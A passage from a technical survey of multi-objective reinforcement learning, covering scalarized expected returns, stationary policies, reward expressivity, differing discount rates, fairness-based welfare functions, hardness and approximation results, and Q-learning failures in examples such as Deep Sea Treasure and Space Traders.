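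The function is strictly increasing, and the Pareto front is the whole segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). So even a user with an increasing utility function may have no best policy, on the front or elsewhere. In practice the loss is small, because the agent can use a tiny positive probability. But an algorithm that keeps lowering the probability to improve its score might eventually round it down to zero and end up with the worst policy of all. If the agent isn't allowed to randomize, a best policy does exist, because there are only two policies and the better one scores 1.5.

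### Stationary policies are enough from a fixed start

The jump in the utility function causes the trouble in Theorem 3. By Theorem 5, if $u$ is continuous and the problem is finite, then for each starting state some stationary policy is optimal under SER among all policies, including those with memory. This stationary policy may need to randomize.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that policies with memory achieve only value vectors that stationary policies also achieve. From a fixed starting state, the occupancy measure of any policy satisfies the equations from the two-state problem. Some stationary policy therefore has the same occupancy measure, and so the same value vector.

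The second part shows that a best value exists. The value vectors of stationary policies fill a region with finitely many corners, each of which is the value vector of a deterministic policy. This region is bounded and includes its edges, so any continuous function on it reaches a maximum.

Rodriguez-Soto states the first part too strongly in Lemma 1, where he claims that one stationary policy can match a given policy's values from every state at once. In the chain, a policy that takes $a_2$ if the run began in $s_1$ and $a_3$ if it began in $s_2$ has values (3, 20) and (3, 1) from those states. Under any stationary policy, the value from $s_1$ is exactly (1, 0) more than the value from $s_2$, so none can match both. The statement is correct for one starting state or one fixed distribution over starting states, which is enough for Theorem 5.

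The theorem shows that nonlinear objectives do not always require policies with memory, contrary to a common claim. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) make this claim for an agent that repeatedly chooses between one unit of one reward and one unit of another and wants to maximize the smaller total. They suggest that its best choice may depend on how much of each it has already received. But they apply the minimum to expected totals, as SER does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two expected totals always add up to 10, so the smaller one cannot exceed 5. A memoryless policy that tosses a fair coin at every step achieves (5, 5). Strict alternation gives about (5.26, 4.74), which is slightly worse.

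Their remark is right for agents that score each run separately or may not randomize. Rodriguez-Soto extends Theorem 5 to ESR by also assuming that stationary policies can produce every return that other policies can. But this extension fails in Vamplew and Foale's example with a random first reward, where a stationary policy can produce every possible return and an agent with memory still gets twice the average utility.

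### When one policy is best everywhere

A user who wants a policy that is optimal from every state can rely on a smaller family of utility functions. Theorem 6 covers functions of the form

$$u(\mathbf v)=h(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v+b),$$

where $h$ is strictly increasing. For these, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every state. Since $h$ is increasing, it ranks value vectors in the same order as the weighted sum inside it. The agent can therefore solve the ordinary problem with the reward $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r$, and the classical theorem supplies the policy.

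In the chain, take $u(x,y)=(x+y/20)^3$. From $s_2$, the weighted sums are 3 for $a_2$ and 3.05 for $a_3$. From $s_1$, both sums are larger by 1 because the first step adds the same amount to each option. Cubing preserves the order of the sums, so $a_3$ is better from both states. The Chebyshev function and the smooth function from Theorem 2 cannot be written in this form, because the rate at which they trade one objective for the other depends on how much reward the agent has already collected.

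The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since other functions also have a policy that is optimal everywhere in some problems. It also applies only to SER. For ESR, Rodriguez-Soto gives a counterexample with a single reward. The agent first receives 10 and then chooses between a sure 19 and a fair coin that pays 10 or 30. The utility function is

$$u(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\le 10,\\ 200+19(x-20) & \text{if } 10\le x\le 20,\\ 10x & \text{if } x\ge 20.\end{cases}$$

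Without the first 10, the sure payment has an expected utility of 181 and the coin 155. Counting the first 10, the possible totals are 29 for the sure payment and 20 or 40 for the coin, and the coin has the higher expected utility, 300 against 290. The preference changes because the utility function rises steeply between 10 and 20. An agent with nothing could end up with only 10 if it chooses the coin, while an agent that already has 10 will end up with at least 20 either way.

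### What a single reward can express

Theorem 6 describes utility functions for which a single reward can replace several. Skalse and Abate ask which tasks allow this when the reward is Markovian, meaning that it is a single number that depends only on the current state and action. They define a multi-objective task as any complete ranking of the stationary policies that depends only on the expected total of each objective. A reward expresses the task if it ranks all stationary policies in the same order, in the same environment and with the same discount factor.

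Their Theorem 1 shows that if any Markovian reward expresses the task, then a weighted sum of the original rewards expresses it too. In the chain, whatever single reward the designer chooses, the value from $s_1$ is a constant plus $p$ times the difference between the rewards for $a_2$ and $a_3$. As $p$ increases, the value therefore rises, falls or stays the same throughout. Under the Chebyshev ranking, policies get better until $p=0.75$ and then get worse, so no single reward can reproduce that ranking.

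The general proof again uses the fact that values are linear in the occupancy measure. If the task depends only on the expected totals, changing the occupancy measure without changing any of these totals cannot affect the ranking, so it cannot affect the value under the single reward either. A linear function that stays constant under every such change must be a weighted sum of the totals.

It follows that, outside degenerate cases, no Markovian reward expresses any of these four tasks:

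- ranking policies by the first objective and using the second only to break ties, which is called a lexicographic order;
- maximizing the smallest expected total;
- reaching as many thresholds as possible, with one threshold for each objective;
- maximizing one objective once another has reached a threshold.

An example of a degenerate case is a threshold that every policy already satisfies.

The result holds only if the reward must reproduce the whole ranking of policies. If the designer only wants a particular deterministic stationary policy to be optimal, a suitable Markovian reward always exists. In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, a large reward for the 74-unit treasure was enough. Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger requirement because learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

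In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, an agent chooses once among rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the user has a lexicographic preference for the first objective. Maximizing the reward $10x+y$ selects (1, 1), as the user wants, but the reward misranks other policies. A policy that picks (1, 1) 99% of the time and (0, 1) otherwise has the value (0.99, 1) and scores 10.9, while always taking (1, 0) scores only 10, even though the user prefers it. A large enough weight on $x$ would correct this pair, but not pairs that are even closer in the first objective. Rodriguez-Soto calls a function "quasi-representative" if it selects exactly the policies that the user considers best, whether or not it ranks the others correctly. He proves that one exists whenever a complete and transitive preference has a best policy from each state. His construction gives positive scores to the best outcomes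 and zero to everything else, so the designer would already have to know the solution.

A second theorem by Skalse and Abate, concerning ESR, applies to discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. This rules out the usual utility functions for risk aversion. For example, a designer cannot make an agent more cautious by choosing a new Markovian reward whose return is always the logarithm of the original return. The theorem covers sequences that a particular environment may not allow, and other transformations are possible in an environment where each state can be reached by only one path. Adding the accrued reward to the state also avoids the limitation, because the reward can then depend on it.

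An agent can still learn such tasks by other means. If the utility function $u$ is differentiable, Skalse and Abate suggest computing how a small change in the policy's parameters affects $u$ of all the expected totals, then adjusting the parameters to increase it. This method would adjust $p$ directly in the chain with a smooth function, without needing a score for $s_2$.

### Objectives with different discount rates

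So far all objectives have shared one discount factor. If the factors differ, even a weighted sum can lose the properties that made it convenient. Suppose the first objective has a discount factor of 0.9 and the second 0.5. After $t$ steps, the weight of the first relative to the second has grown by a factor of $(0.9/0.5)^t=1.8^t$, which is about 19 after five steps and 357 after ten. A plan made at the start uses these shifted weights for later decisions, but an agent that makes a new plan after five steps starts again from the original weights.

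*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses these two factors to model procrastination. Each day an agent either works or plays. Work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play gives 0.5 with a factor of 0.5. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---:|
| Always play | 1.00 |
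| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

Play today is worth 0.5, and work today is worth 0.3. Seen from today, however, work tomorrow is worth 0.27 and play tomorrow only 0.25, so the best plan is to play for one day and work from then on. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so if it makes a new plan every day, it plays forever and gets the lowest value in the table.

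Stationary policies are not sufficient here even with a fixed starting state, although they were for continuous utility functions with one discount factor. If the agent plays with a fixed probability $q$ each day, its value is $3-2q$, which is at most 3.00, while the best plan gets 3.20. The earlier argument fails because the policy has a different occupancy measure under each discount factor. Under the best plan, play makes up half of the discounted days at a factor of 0.5 but a tenth of them at 0.9. A stationary policy plays the same share of discounted days under both factors, so it cannot match both.

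Pitis then proves that the problem is general. He starts from the usual axioms of expected utility theory, for each objective and for the combined preference, and adds two main conditions. One is that if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, the combined preference is too. The other is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions to be the same as its preferences tomorrow. He also assumes that the method of combination works for any set of individual preferences and ignores none of them. His Theorem 4 shows that no combined preference can satisfy all these conditions if the discount factors may differ. (The problem also has to offer at least three policies of which none is a mixture of the other two.)

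The proof uses a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under the first condition and the axioms of expected utility, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values. If two plans are equally good for the patient objective but differ by $D$ for the impatient one, whose weight is $w$, their combined values differ by $wD$. Putting the same action before both plans discounts the impatient objective's difference to $0.5D$, so the combined difference becomes $0.5wD$. Dynamic consistency gives the combined value its own Bellman equation with a single discount factor, which must therefore be 0.5. The same argument with two plans that differ only for the patient objective shows that the factor must be 0.9, which is a contradiction.

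The theorem requires giving something up, and Pitis chooses to keep dynamic consistency and let the combined reward depend on the past. This adds one number per objective to the state. In the example, the agent only has to track how the relative weights have changed since the first day. By the second day, the relative weight of work has grown by a factor of 1.8, so the reward for work counts as 0.54 against 0.5 for play, and the agent starts working as planned.

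This solution gives the starting date a lot of influence. If an agent serves a patient and an impatient person, the patient one will eventually determine almost everything it does, merely because time has passed. The impatient person may well object that today matters as much to them now as it did on the first day. The objection is stronger if the agent serves several generations, since people born later never agreed to the original plan. For such cases Pitis proposes historical discounting, which gives up some consistency to make the result fairer between generations.

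### Counting steps is easier than forgetting them

One might still prefer a stationary policy for its simplicity and accept some loss of value. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the agent to stationary policies can make the computation harder. The agent in this paper acts for several people, called principals, each with their own rewards and discount factor, and maximizes the sum of their expected total discounted rewards.

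In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them \$3 million a year. They can expand it once, which costs each of them \$1 million that year and raises their annual earnings to \$6 million each afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. In millions of dollars, the discounted totals are:

| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
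| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand immediately and Bob never wants to, although they receive identical payments. The sum is highest if they wait two years. A deterministic stationary policy can only expand immediately or never, so its sum is at most 13.50. Waiting with probability 3/4 each year raises this to 13.67. The paper gives this probability as 1/4, which would yield only 13.25. No fixed probability gives more than 13.68, so waiting two years does better than any policy that doesn't depend on time.

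For general problems, Bahmani and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some stationary policy reaches a given sum. The problem remains NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic, and even if there are only two principals with identical rewards.

The proof translates a standard hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, into a decision process. The formula consists of clauses such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$", and the process has a state for each variable and for its negation. The agent can reach these states by a short path of two steps or a long path of three. In each state, it can either gain 1 now and lose 1 at every later step, or lose 1 now and gain 1 at every later step. When the two principals have discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4, the immediate gain is better after two steps and the later gains are better after three, because the more patient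 principal has more relative weight by then.

A stationary policy must make the same choice in a state whether the agent arrived by a short path or a long one. To get the highest possible sum, the agent must therefore direct the short and long paths to different states. The long paths, which start from the clauses, must lead to true statements, and the short paths, which start from the variables, must lead to false ones. This is possible only if some truth assignment to the variables satisfies every clause. A policy that depends on the step count doesn't have this restriction, since it can choose one option after two steps and the other after three.

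An optimal policy needs no memory beyond a count of the steps taken. After enough time the most patient principal outweighs the others, so the agent can switch permanently to that principal's best stationary policy, using the next most patient principal to break ties. The algorithm computes this final policy first, then works backwards through the earlier steps, choosing the best action for each state and time. The resulting policy is deterministic. The computation takes polynomial time if the discount factors are not too close together. In tests with two principals and up to 2,000 states, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states.

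If the factors are very close, the patient principal takes much longer to dominate. In one family of examples, factors of about 0.526 and 0.524 require the algorithm to look 762 steps ahead. With factors of about 0.50251 and 0.50249, it has to look more than 120,000 steps ahead.

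## Dividing goods fairly: what each criterion costs to compute

With different discount factors, planning became hard once the agent had to use a stationary policy. A nonlinear utility function can make planning hard even if all objectives share one discount factor and nothing is random. For example, an agent might hand out indivisible items one at a time. The state is the next item, the action is the choice of user who gets it, and the reward is the item's value to that user, counted toward that user's objective. The return vector lists the value each user ends up with.

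Suppose there are two users, who both value the three items at 4, 3 and 3, and utility is Nash welfare, the product of the two totals. The best single division gives one user the 4 and the other user both 3s, for a product of 24. The agent can also randomize:

| Policy | Expected totals | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The 4 to user 1, both 3s to user 2 | (4, 6) | 24 | 24 |
| One coin decides who gets the 4, the other user gets both 3s | (5, 5) | 25 | 24 |
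| The 4 to user 1, one 3 to user 1 with probability 1/3, the rest to user 2 | (5, 5) | 25 | 23 |
| A separate coin for each item | (5, 5) | 25 | 16.5 |
| One coin decides who gets everything | (5, 5) | 25 | 0 |

The totals always add up to 10, so the highest possible SER score is 25. Four very different policies achieve it, with ESR scores ranging from 24 down to 0. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) warns about cases like the last row and concludes that an algorithm that approximates SER guarantees nothing about ESR.

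### Splitting numbers into equal halves

Under ESR, an optimal policy here can assign each item to one user without randomness or memory, because the agent can settle the whole division in advance. Finding the right division is still hard.

If the items are worth $S$ in total to each of two identical users, and user 1 receives $x$, the product is

$$x(S-x)=\frac{S^2}{4}-\Big(x-\frac S2\Big)^2 .$$

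The product reaches $S^2/4$ only if both users get exactly half. We can therefore use an algorithm that maximizes ESR to check whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. For items worth 4, 3 and 3, the best product is 24 instead of 25, so no equal split exists. With a fourth item worth 2, the best product is 36, which equals $12^2/4$, because $4 + 2 = 3 + 3$.

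With two identical users, the agent could settle for an approximation, since rounding the values makes a nearly equal split easy to find, but with many users even a rough approximation can be infeasible to compute. Suppose $n$ identical users share items whose values are whole numbers adding up to $nB$. If an equal division exists, everyone gets $B$ and the product is $B^n$. If not, the best possible division gives one user $B-1$, another $B+1$ and everyone else $B$, so the product is at most $(1-1/B^2)B^n$.

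This gap is tiny, but repeating the problem widens it. If there are $B^2$ separate groups of users, each with its own copy of the items and no use for the other groups' items, the overall product is the product of the groups' products. Without an equal division, the best overall product is then less than 37% of what it would be with one, because $(1-1/B^2)^{B^2}$ is below $1/e$. An algorithm that always achieved at least 37% of the best product could therefore be used to determine whether an equal division exists, which is NP-hard even when $B$ is small enough to make $B^2$ copies manageable. With more copies, the same argument rules out any other fixed percentage.

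Some papers define Nash welfare as the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product. The root shrinks the gap again, so this construction no longer works. But research on fair division has shown by other means that the maximum geometric mean is hard to approximate to better than some constant factor when users value items differently. Every division corresponds to a run of the decision process with the same utility, so this limit also applies to ESR, even though the environment is deterministic.

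### Keeping a table of totals

Dynamic programming on the augmented state, which includes the totals so far, reduces computation by merging partial divisions that lead to the same totals. Suppose two identical users share 60 items with whole-number values of up to 100. There are more than $10^{18}$ possible divisions. But user 1's total is at most 6,000 and determines user 2's total, so the table has at most about 360,000 augmented states. With five users, the agent has to track four totals, which can take about 54 trillion combinations. The table also becomes too large if the values have 20 digits. The method therefore suits problems with few objectives and coarse rewards.

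If the rewards are not coarse, the agent can round its accrued totals. Peng and colleagues do this in Reward-Aware Value Iteration, which applies the Bellman recursion to the augmented state but rounds each accrued total down to a multiple of a small number $\alpha$. Each rounding loses less than $\alpha$, so after $T$ steps every recorded total is too low by less than $T\alpha$. If errors of this size change the utility by less than $\epsilon$, the algorithm's estimate of each run's utility is off by less than $\epsilon$, and the policy it picks is within $2\epsilon$ of the best.

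With rewards between 0 and 1, the table needs about $T/\alpha$ values for each total, or $(T/\alpha)^d$ combinations for $d$ objectives. For a fixed number of objectives, the running time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, but it grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so the guarantee does not contradict the hardness result for many users. Peng and colleagues believe theirs is the first provable approximation guarantee for ESR. They note that earlier algorithms, which give the accrued reward to a neural network as input, performed well in experiments but had no such guarantee.

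The guarantee holds only if small changes in the totals always cause small changes in utility. The sum of logarithms violates this condition near zero. So does a utility function that depends only on whether a user gets at least 5 units, because rounding 5 down to 4.99 turns success into failure. The algorithm still runs in such cases, but its error may be large. The reward must also be fixed for each state and action. With a weighted sum, the agent can replace a random reward with its average, but under ESR an item worth 0 or 8 with equal probability is not equivalent to one worth 4.

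### A convex program for the expected totals

Under SER, the planner can avoid the search through divisions by optimizing over occupancy measures, which form a convex set. With $x(s,a)$ again denoting the entries of the occupancy measure, the program is

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ u\Big(\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,\mathbf r(s,a)\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

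The constraints, called flow constraints, are the equations for visits from the two-state problem. If $u$ is concave, this is a convex program, so every local maximum is a global maximum, and standard solvers can approximate it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Kim and colleagues observe that people who use SER typically choose a concave function to promote balance, so the condition is often met in practice. The product is not concave, but the sum of logarithms is, and under SER the two rank policies in the same order.

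In the item problem there is no discounting, and every run passes through each item once. The flow constraints therefore require only that the probabilities for each item add up to 1. If user 1 gets item $i$ with probability $x_i$, the program becomes

$$\max_{0\le x_i\le 1}\ \log(4x_1+3x_2+3x_3)+\log(10-4x_1-3x_2-3x_3).$$

At the maximum, each user's expected value is 5. One solution is $x=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which corresponds to the separate coins in the table. Another is $(1,\tfrac13,0)$, which randomizes only the second item. With 60 items the program has only 60 such variables, and it doesn't matter whether the values split evenly.

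The program also determines who should get each item when users value items differently. Under the sum of logarithms, a small increase in a user's expected total $V$ adds $1/V$ per unit to the objective. An optimal solution therefore gives each item to the user for whom the item's value divided by $V$ is highest, and the agent may randomize only between tied users. Suppose user 2 values the first item, which is worth 4 to user 1, at only 1. The same solution, $(1,\tfrac13,0)$, still gives both users an expected 5. The first item's value divided by $V$ is 4/5 for user 1 and 1/5 for user 2, so user 1 gets it for certain. For the other two items the ratio is 3/5 for both users, so the agent may randomize.

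A linear program is enough to maximize the smaller expected total. It maximizes a number $v$ under the additional constraint that each expected total is at least $v$.

Concave utility reinforcement learning extends this approach to any concave function of the occupancy measure. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists imitation of an expert, exploration and matching a target distribution among its applications, and weighted sums as a special case. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) point out in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the framework is no more general than SER in finite problems, because one can treat the count for each state-action pair as a separate objective.

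### Without concavity

If $u$ is continuous but not concave, some stationary policy is still optimal from a given start, but a solver may not find it. Suppose utility is the sum of the squared expected totals, user 2 values every item half as much as user 1, and the agent gives each item to user 1 with the same probability $x$. The score is $100x^2+25(1-x)^2$. Hill climbing that starts above $x=0.2$ ends at $x=1$ with a score of 100, but if it starts below 0.2, it ends at $x=0$ with a score of 25.

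In this example one can simply compare the two ends, but in general SER without concavity can be as hard as ESR. To see this, add one objective per item that pays 1 if user 1 gets the item, so that its expected total is $x_i$. Then let the utility be

$$u=-(V_1-V_2)^2-\sum_i x_i(1-x_i).$$

The first term penalizes unequal totals, and the sum penalizes randomizing. The score can reach zero only if the agent assigns every item with certainty and both totals are equal, so maximizing it solves the partition problem. For 4, 3 and 3, the best score is about −0.22, so again no equal split exists.

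This construction needs two more objectives than there are items. With only a few objectives and a continuous $u$, a planner can lay a fine grid over the attainable value vectors and compare their $u$ scores.

### Estimating the averages from samples

The convex program requires known transition probabilities and a separate variable for every state and action. In large problems, an agent usually adjusts the parameters of its policy after observing sample runs. It needs the gradient of the score, which by the chain rule is

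$$\nabla u(\mathbf V)=\sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial V_i}\,\nabla V_i .$$

At each step, the agent improves a weighted sum whose weights depend on its own expected totals. It has to estimate these totals from samples, and because the derivative that gives the weights is nonlinear, the estimated weights are biased.

Take the policy $(1,\tfrac13,0)$ and the sum of logarithms. Both users expect 5, so both weights should be 1/5 and the agent should leave the policy alone. In two thirds of the runs, however, the users get 4 and 6, and in the others they get 7 and 3. If the agent estimates the totals from a single run, the weights average 0.214 for user 1 and 0.222 for user 2. On average it therefore shifts probability towards user 2, although the policy is already optimal. With two runs per estimate, the weights average 0.208 and 0.210, and with 100 runs both are about 0.2002. Repeating the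 update many times does not remove this bias, but larger batches reduce it. (For the product of two totals, each weight is simply the other user's total, so the problem does not arise.)

The score itself is easier to estimate under ESR because the utility of a single run is an unbiased estimate of $\mathbb E[u(\mathbf R)]$. Under SER, the utility of an estimated average is generally a biased estimate of the score.

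For concave functions under SER, the bias determined how much data the known algorithms needed. Let $\epsilon$ be the shortfall from the best score that the user will accept. If we know only that the derivatives of $u$ change at a limited rate, the bound on the bias falls only as one over the square root of the batch size, so guaranteeing a bias of at most $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ runs at every step. Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal, in *Joint Optimization of Concave Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a policy gradient algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ runs in total. Their bound also grows with the fourth power of the number of objectives and the eighth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

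In March 2026, Ganesh and Aggarwal reduced the requirement to $1/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate in ordinary reinforcement learning. For $\epsilon=0.01$, the requirement falls from $10^8$ to $10^4$, ignoring constant factors.

Their method usually uses small batches and occasionally a large one. At each step, the agent draws a level $q$ with probability $2^{-q}$ and samples $2^q$ runs. It computes the weights once from all these runs and once from the first half of them, multiplies the difference by $2^q$, and adds the result to an estimate from a single run. On average over the levels, the estimates for intermediate batch sizes cancel, leaving only the estimate for the largest batch. If the largest batch has 1,024 runs, the method has the same bias as a 1,024-run estimate but needs only about ten runs per step on average, though the individual estimates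 vary more.

If the second derivatives of $u$ also change at a limited rate, plain batches are enough. The bias for a batch of $B$ runs is then proportional to $1/B$, which is consistent with the item example, where doubling the batch roughly halved the error in each weight. About $1/\epsilon$ steps with $1/\epsilon$ runs each are then enough, for the same total of about $1/\epsilon^2$ runs.

Both results require rewards between 0 and 1 and a differentiable $u$. This rules out the smallest expected total, which has a kink where two users tie. The sum of logarithms qualifies only if every user's expected total stays above some positive level. If the chosen type of policy cannot represent the optimum, an additional error remains no matter how many samples the agent collects.

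Ganesh and Aggarwal also assume that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, stays away from zero in every direction. They cite proofs of this for certain policies with continuous actions, but it can fail for simple discrete choices. If a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of giving an item to user 1 through the logistic function, the information is $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the choice becomes certain. An agent that should give the item to one particular user approaches that certainty as it learns.

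### Three welfare functions compared

The choice of welfare function also affects what an agent can learn and how quickly. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) compares three functions of the users' expected totals, so its results concern SER. The functions are Nash welfare, the smallest total, and generalized Gini welfare, a weighted sum that gives more weight to users with smaller totals.

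The functions are tested against four axioms. The first requires a policy that is better for one user and no worse for the others to score higher. The second requires scores to stay the same when the users are renamed. The third, continuity, requires that averaging the occupancy measures of a better and a worse policy can produce any score between theirs. The fourth requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each user's total under one policy to that user's total under the other.

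| Welfare function | Rewards every improvement | Ignores names | Continuous | Depends only on ratios | Regret at most on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | yes | yes | $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ |
| Smallest total | no | yes | yes | no | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ |
| Generalized Gini | yes | yes | yes | no | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ |

The smallest total is 5 for both (5, 5) and (5, 6), so it does not rise when only user 2 gains. The divisions (4, 6) and (6, 4), which tie under all three functions, can test the fourth axiom. Multiplying user 2's values by ten turns them into (4, 60) and (6, 40). Nash welfare is still equal for the two, at 240 each. The smallest total is now higher for (6, 40), while Gini welfare with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is higher for (4, 60), by 20.8 to 16.2.

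Mandal and Gan prove that Nash welfare, up to an increasing transformation, is the only function that satisfies all four axioms, provided that each state has at least four actions. (Strictly, every expected total must also be positive, because (0, 5) and (0, 6) both have a product of 0.) The case for Nash welfare therefore depends largely on the fourth axiom, which is attractive if users report values on their own scales. But if the numbers measure something comparable, such as litres of drinking water, ignoring the scale discards information about who needs help.

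Maximizing Nash welfare can also leave the worst-off user with less than maximizing the smallest expected total would. Suppose one package is worth 1 to each user and another is worth 0 to user 1 and 101 to user 2. The first package maximizes the smallest expected total, whereas maximizing Nash welfare requires choosing between the two at random with nearly equal probabilities, which gives expected totals of (0.505, 50.5). Mandal and Gan prove that with $n$ users, nobody's expected total under Nash welfare falls below $1/n$ of what they would get from maximizing the smallest total, and user 1's total in this example is close to that limit.

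The last column of the table concerns an agent that must learn the transition probabilities over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n$ users. Regret is the sum of its shortfalls from the best policy, and the bounds again leave out logarithmic factors. For Nash welfare the bound grows exponentially with the number of users, and Mandal and Gan prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable. Much of this growth reflects the scale of the product, which can be as large as $H^n$ because each user's total can be as large as $H$. Relative to the largest possible score, the bounds are $nHS\sqrt{AT}$ for Nash welfare and $HS\sqrt{AT}$ for the smallest total, which differ only by a factor of $n$. The exponential growth matters more when even the best policy gives each user a small fraction of $H$, because the highest achievable product is then far below $H^n$.

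The criteria rank differently by computing time. Before each episode, the agent plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that its data still allow. This planning takes polynomial time for Nash welfare and the smallest total. For Gini welfare, the optimization problem has a constraint for every possible ordering of the users, so ten users require more than 3.6 million constraints.

For the smallest total, the regret bound improves by a factor of $H$ if users care only about what they receive over all episodes together. The agent can then learn against an imaginary opponent. The opponent chooses weights for the users before each episode, and the agent tries to maximize the weighted sum. In the item problem, suppose the agent gives the 4 to user 1 in one episode and to user 2 in the next. The smallest total is 4 in each episode, one less than with the best lottery, but both users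 receive 10 over the two episodes, so the regret is zero.

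## Space Traders: how learning algorithms go wrong with nonlinear functions

The planner in the item problem can optimize the whole division at once. Many learning agents instead choose one action at a time, using an estimate of what each action is worth. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$ of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the estimate for the action it took a fraction $\alpha$ (the learning rate) of the way toward the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state.

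The common shortcut for several objectives is to store a vector for each action, apply $u$ to each vector and take the highest-scoring action. The update becomes

$$\mathbf Q(s,a)\leftarrow \mathbf Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\mathbf r+\gamma\,\mathbf Q(s',a^*)-\mathbf Q(s,a)\big],\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}u\big(\mathbf Q(s',a')\big).$$

The shortcut works for a weighted sum. Taking the dot product of both sides of the update with $\mathbf w$ gives the ordinary Q-learning update for the single reward $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r$, and $a^*$ is the action that ordinary Q-learning would pick, so the agent learns the same behaviour. With a nonlinear $u$, the scores do not follow a Q-learning update, and the action with the best score in the next state may be wrong for the run as a whole, as in the two-step chain.

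### Forgetting the time already spent

Van Moffaert and colleagues proposed Q-learning with Chebyshev scores in 2013. A learner of this kind found only three outcomes in Shah and Jeewa's test on Deep Sea Treasure.

The earlier example with weights of 1/50 and 1/16 shows one way this can happen. From the start, the 74-unit treasure scores −1 and the farthest treasure scores −1.125. Suppose the agent applies the function only to the rewards still to come. After three steps, the 74-unit treasure is 14 steps away and still scores −1, because its shortfall in treasure has not changed. The farthest treasure is 16 steps away and scores −15/16, so it now scores higher. Its lead grows as the submarine gets closer, and the agent ends up at the farthest treasure, although the function ranks the 74-unit treasure first.

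Adding the accrued reward to the Q-values before applying $u$ fixes this. The agent then compares the same totals, (74, −17) and (124, −19), in every state and consistently chooses the better one. However, the accrued reward is not enough when transitions are random and the user cares about averages.

### Two planets and nine policies

Kewen Ding, Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley study this case in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, using a problem called Space Traders. A trader delivers a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each planet the trader chooses among three ways to travel, and a failed flight ends the run. The first objective is 1 for a completed round trip and 0 otherwise. The second is minus the time spent.

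| Planet | Flight | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Average time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Indirect | 1 | 12 | – | 12 |
| A | Direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| A | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Indirect | 1 | 10 | – | 10 |
| B | Direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| B | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are nine deterministic policies, with the following success rates and average times:

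| Flight from A | Indirect from B | Direct from B | Teleport from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 22 | 90%, 19.9 | 85%, 12 |
| Direct | **90%, 14.5** | 81%, 12.61 | 76.5%, 5.5 |
| Teleport | 85%, 8.5 | 76.5%, 6.715 | 72.25%, 0 |

The user wants the fastest policy with a success rate of at least 88%. This kind of rule is called thresholded lexicographic ordering. Only three policies meet the threshold, and the fastest of them flies direct from A and indirect from B, so it is the best deterministic policy under SER.

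The baseline algorithm is Q-learning with vectors. It adds the accrued reward to the Q-values before applying the threshold rule, and it accrues expected rewards instead of actual ones because SER depends on average returns. On planet B, the accrued reward in the first objective is always 0, because the trader gets paid only at the end. The agent therefore compares success rates of 1 for the indirect flight, 0.9 for the direct one and 0.85 for the teleporter. It rules out the teleporter and chooses the direct flight, which is faster than the indirect one.

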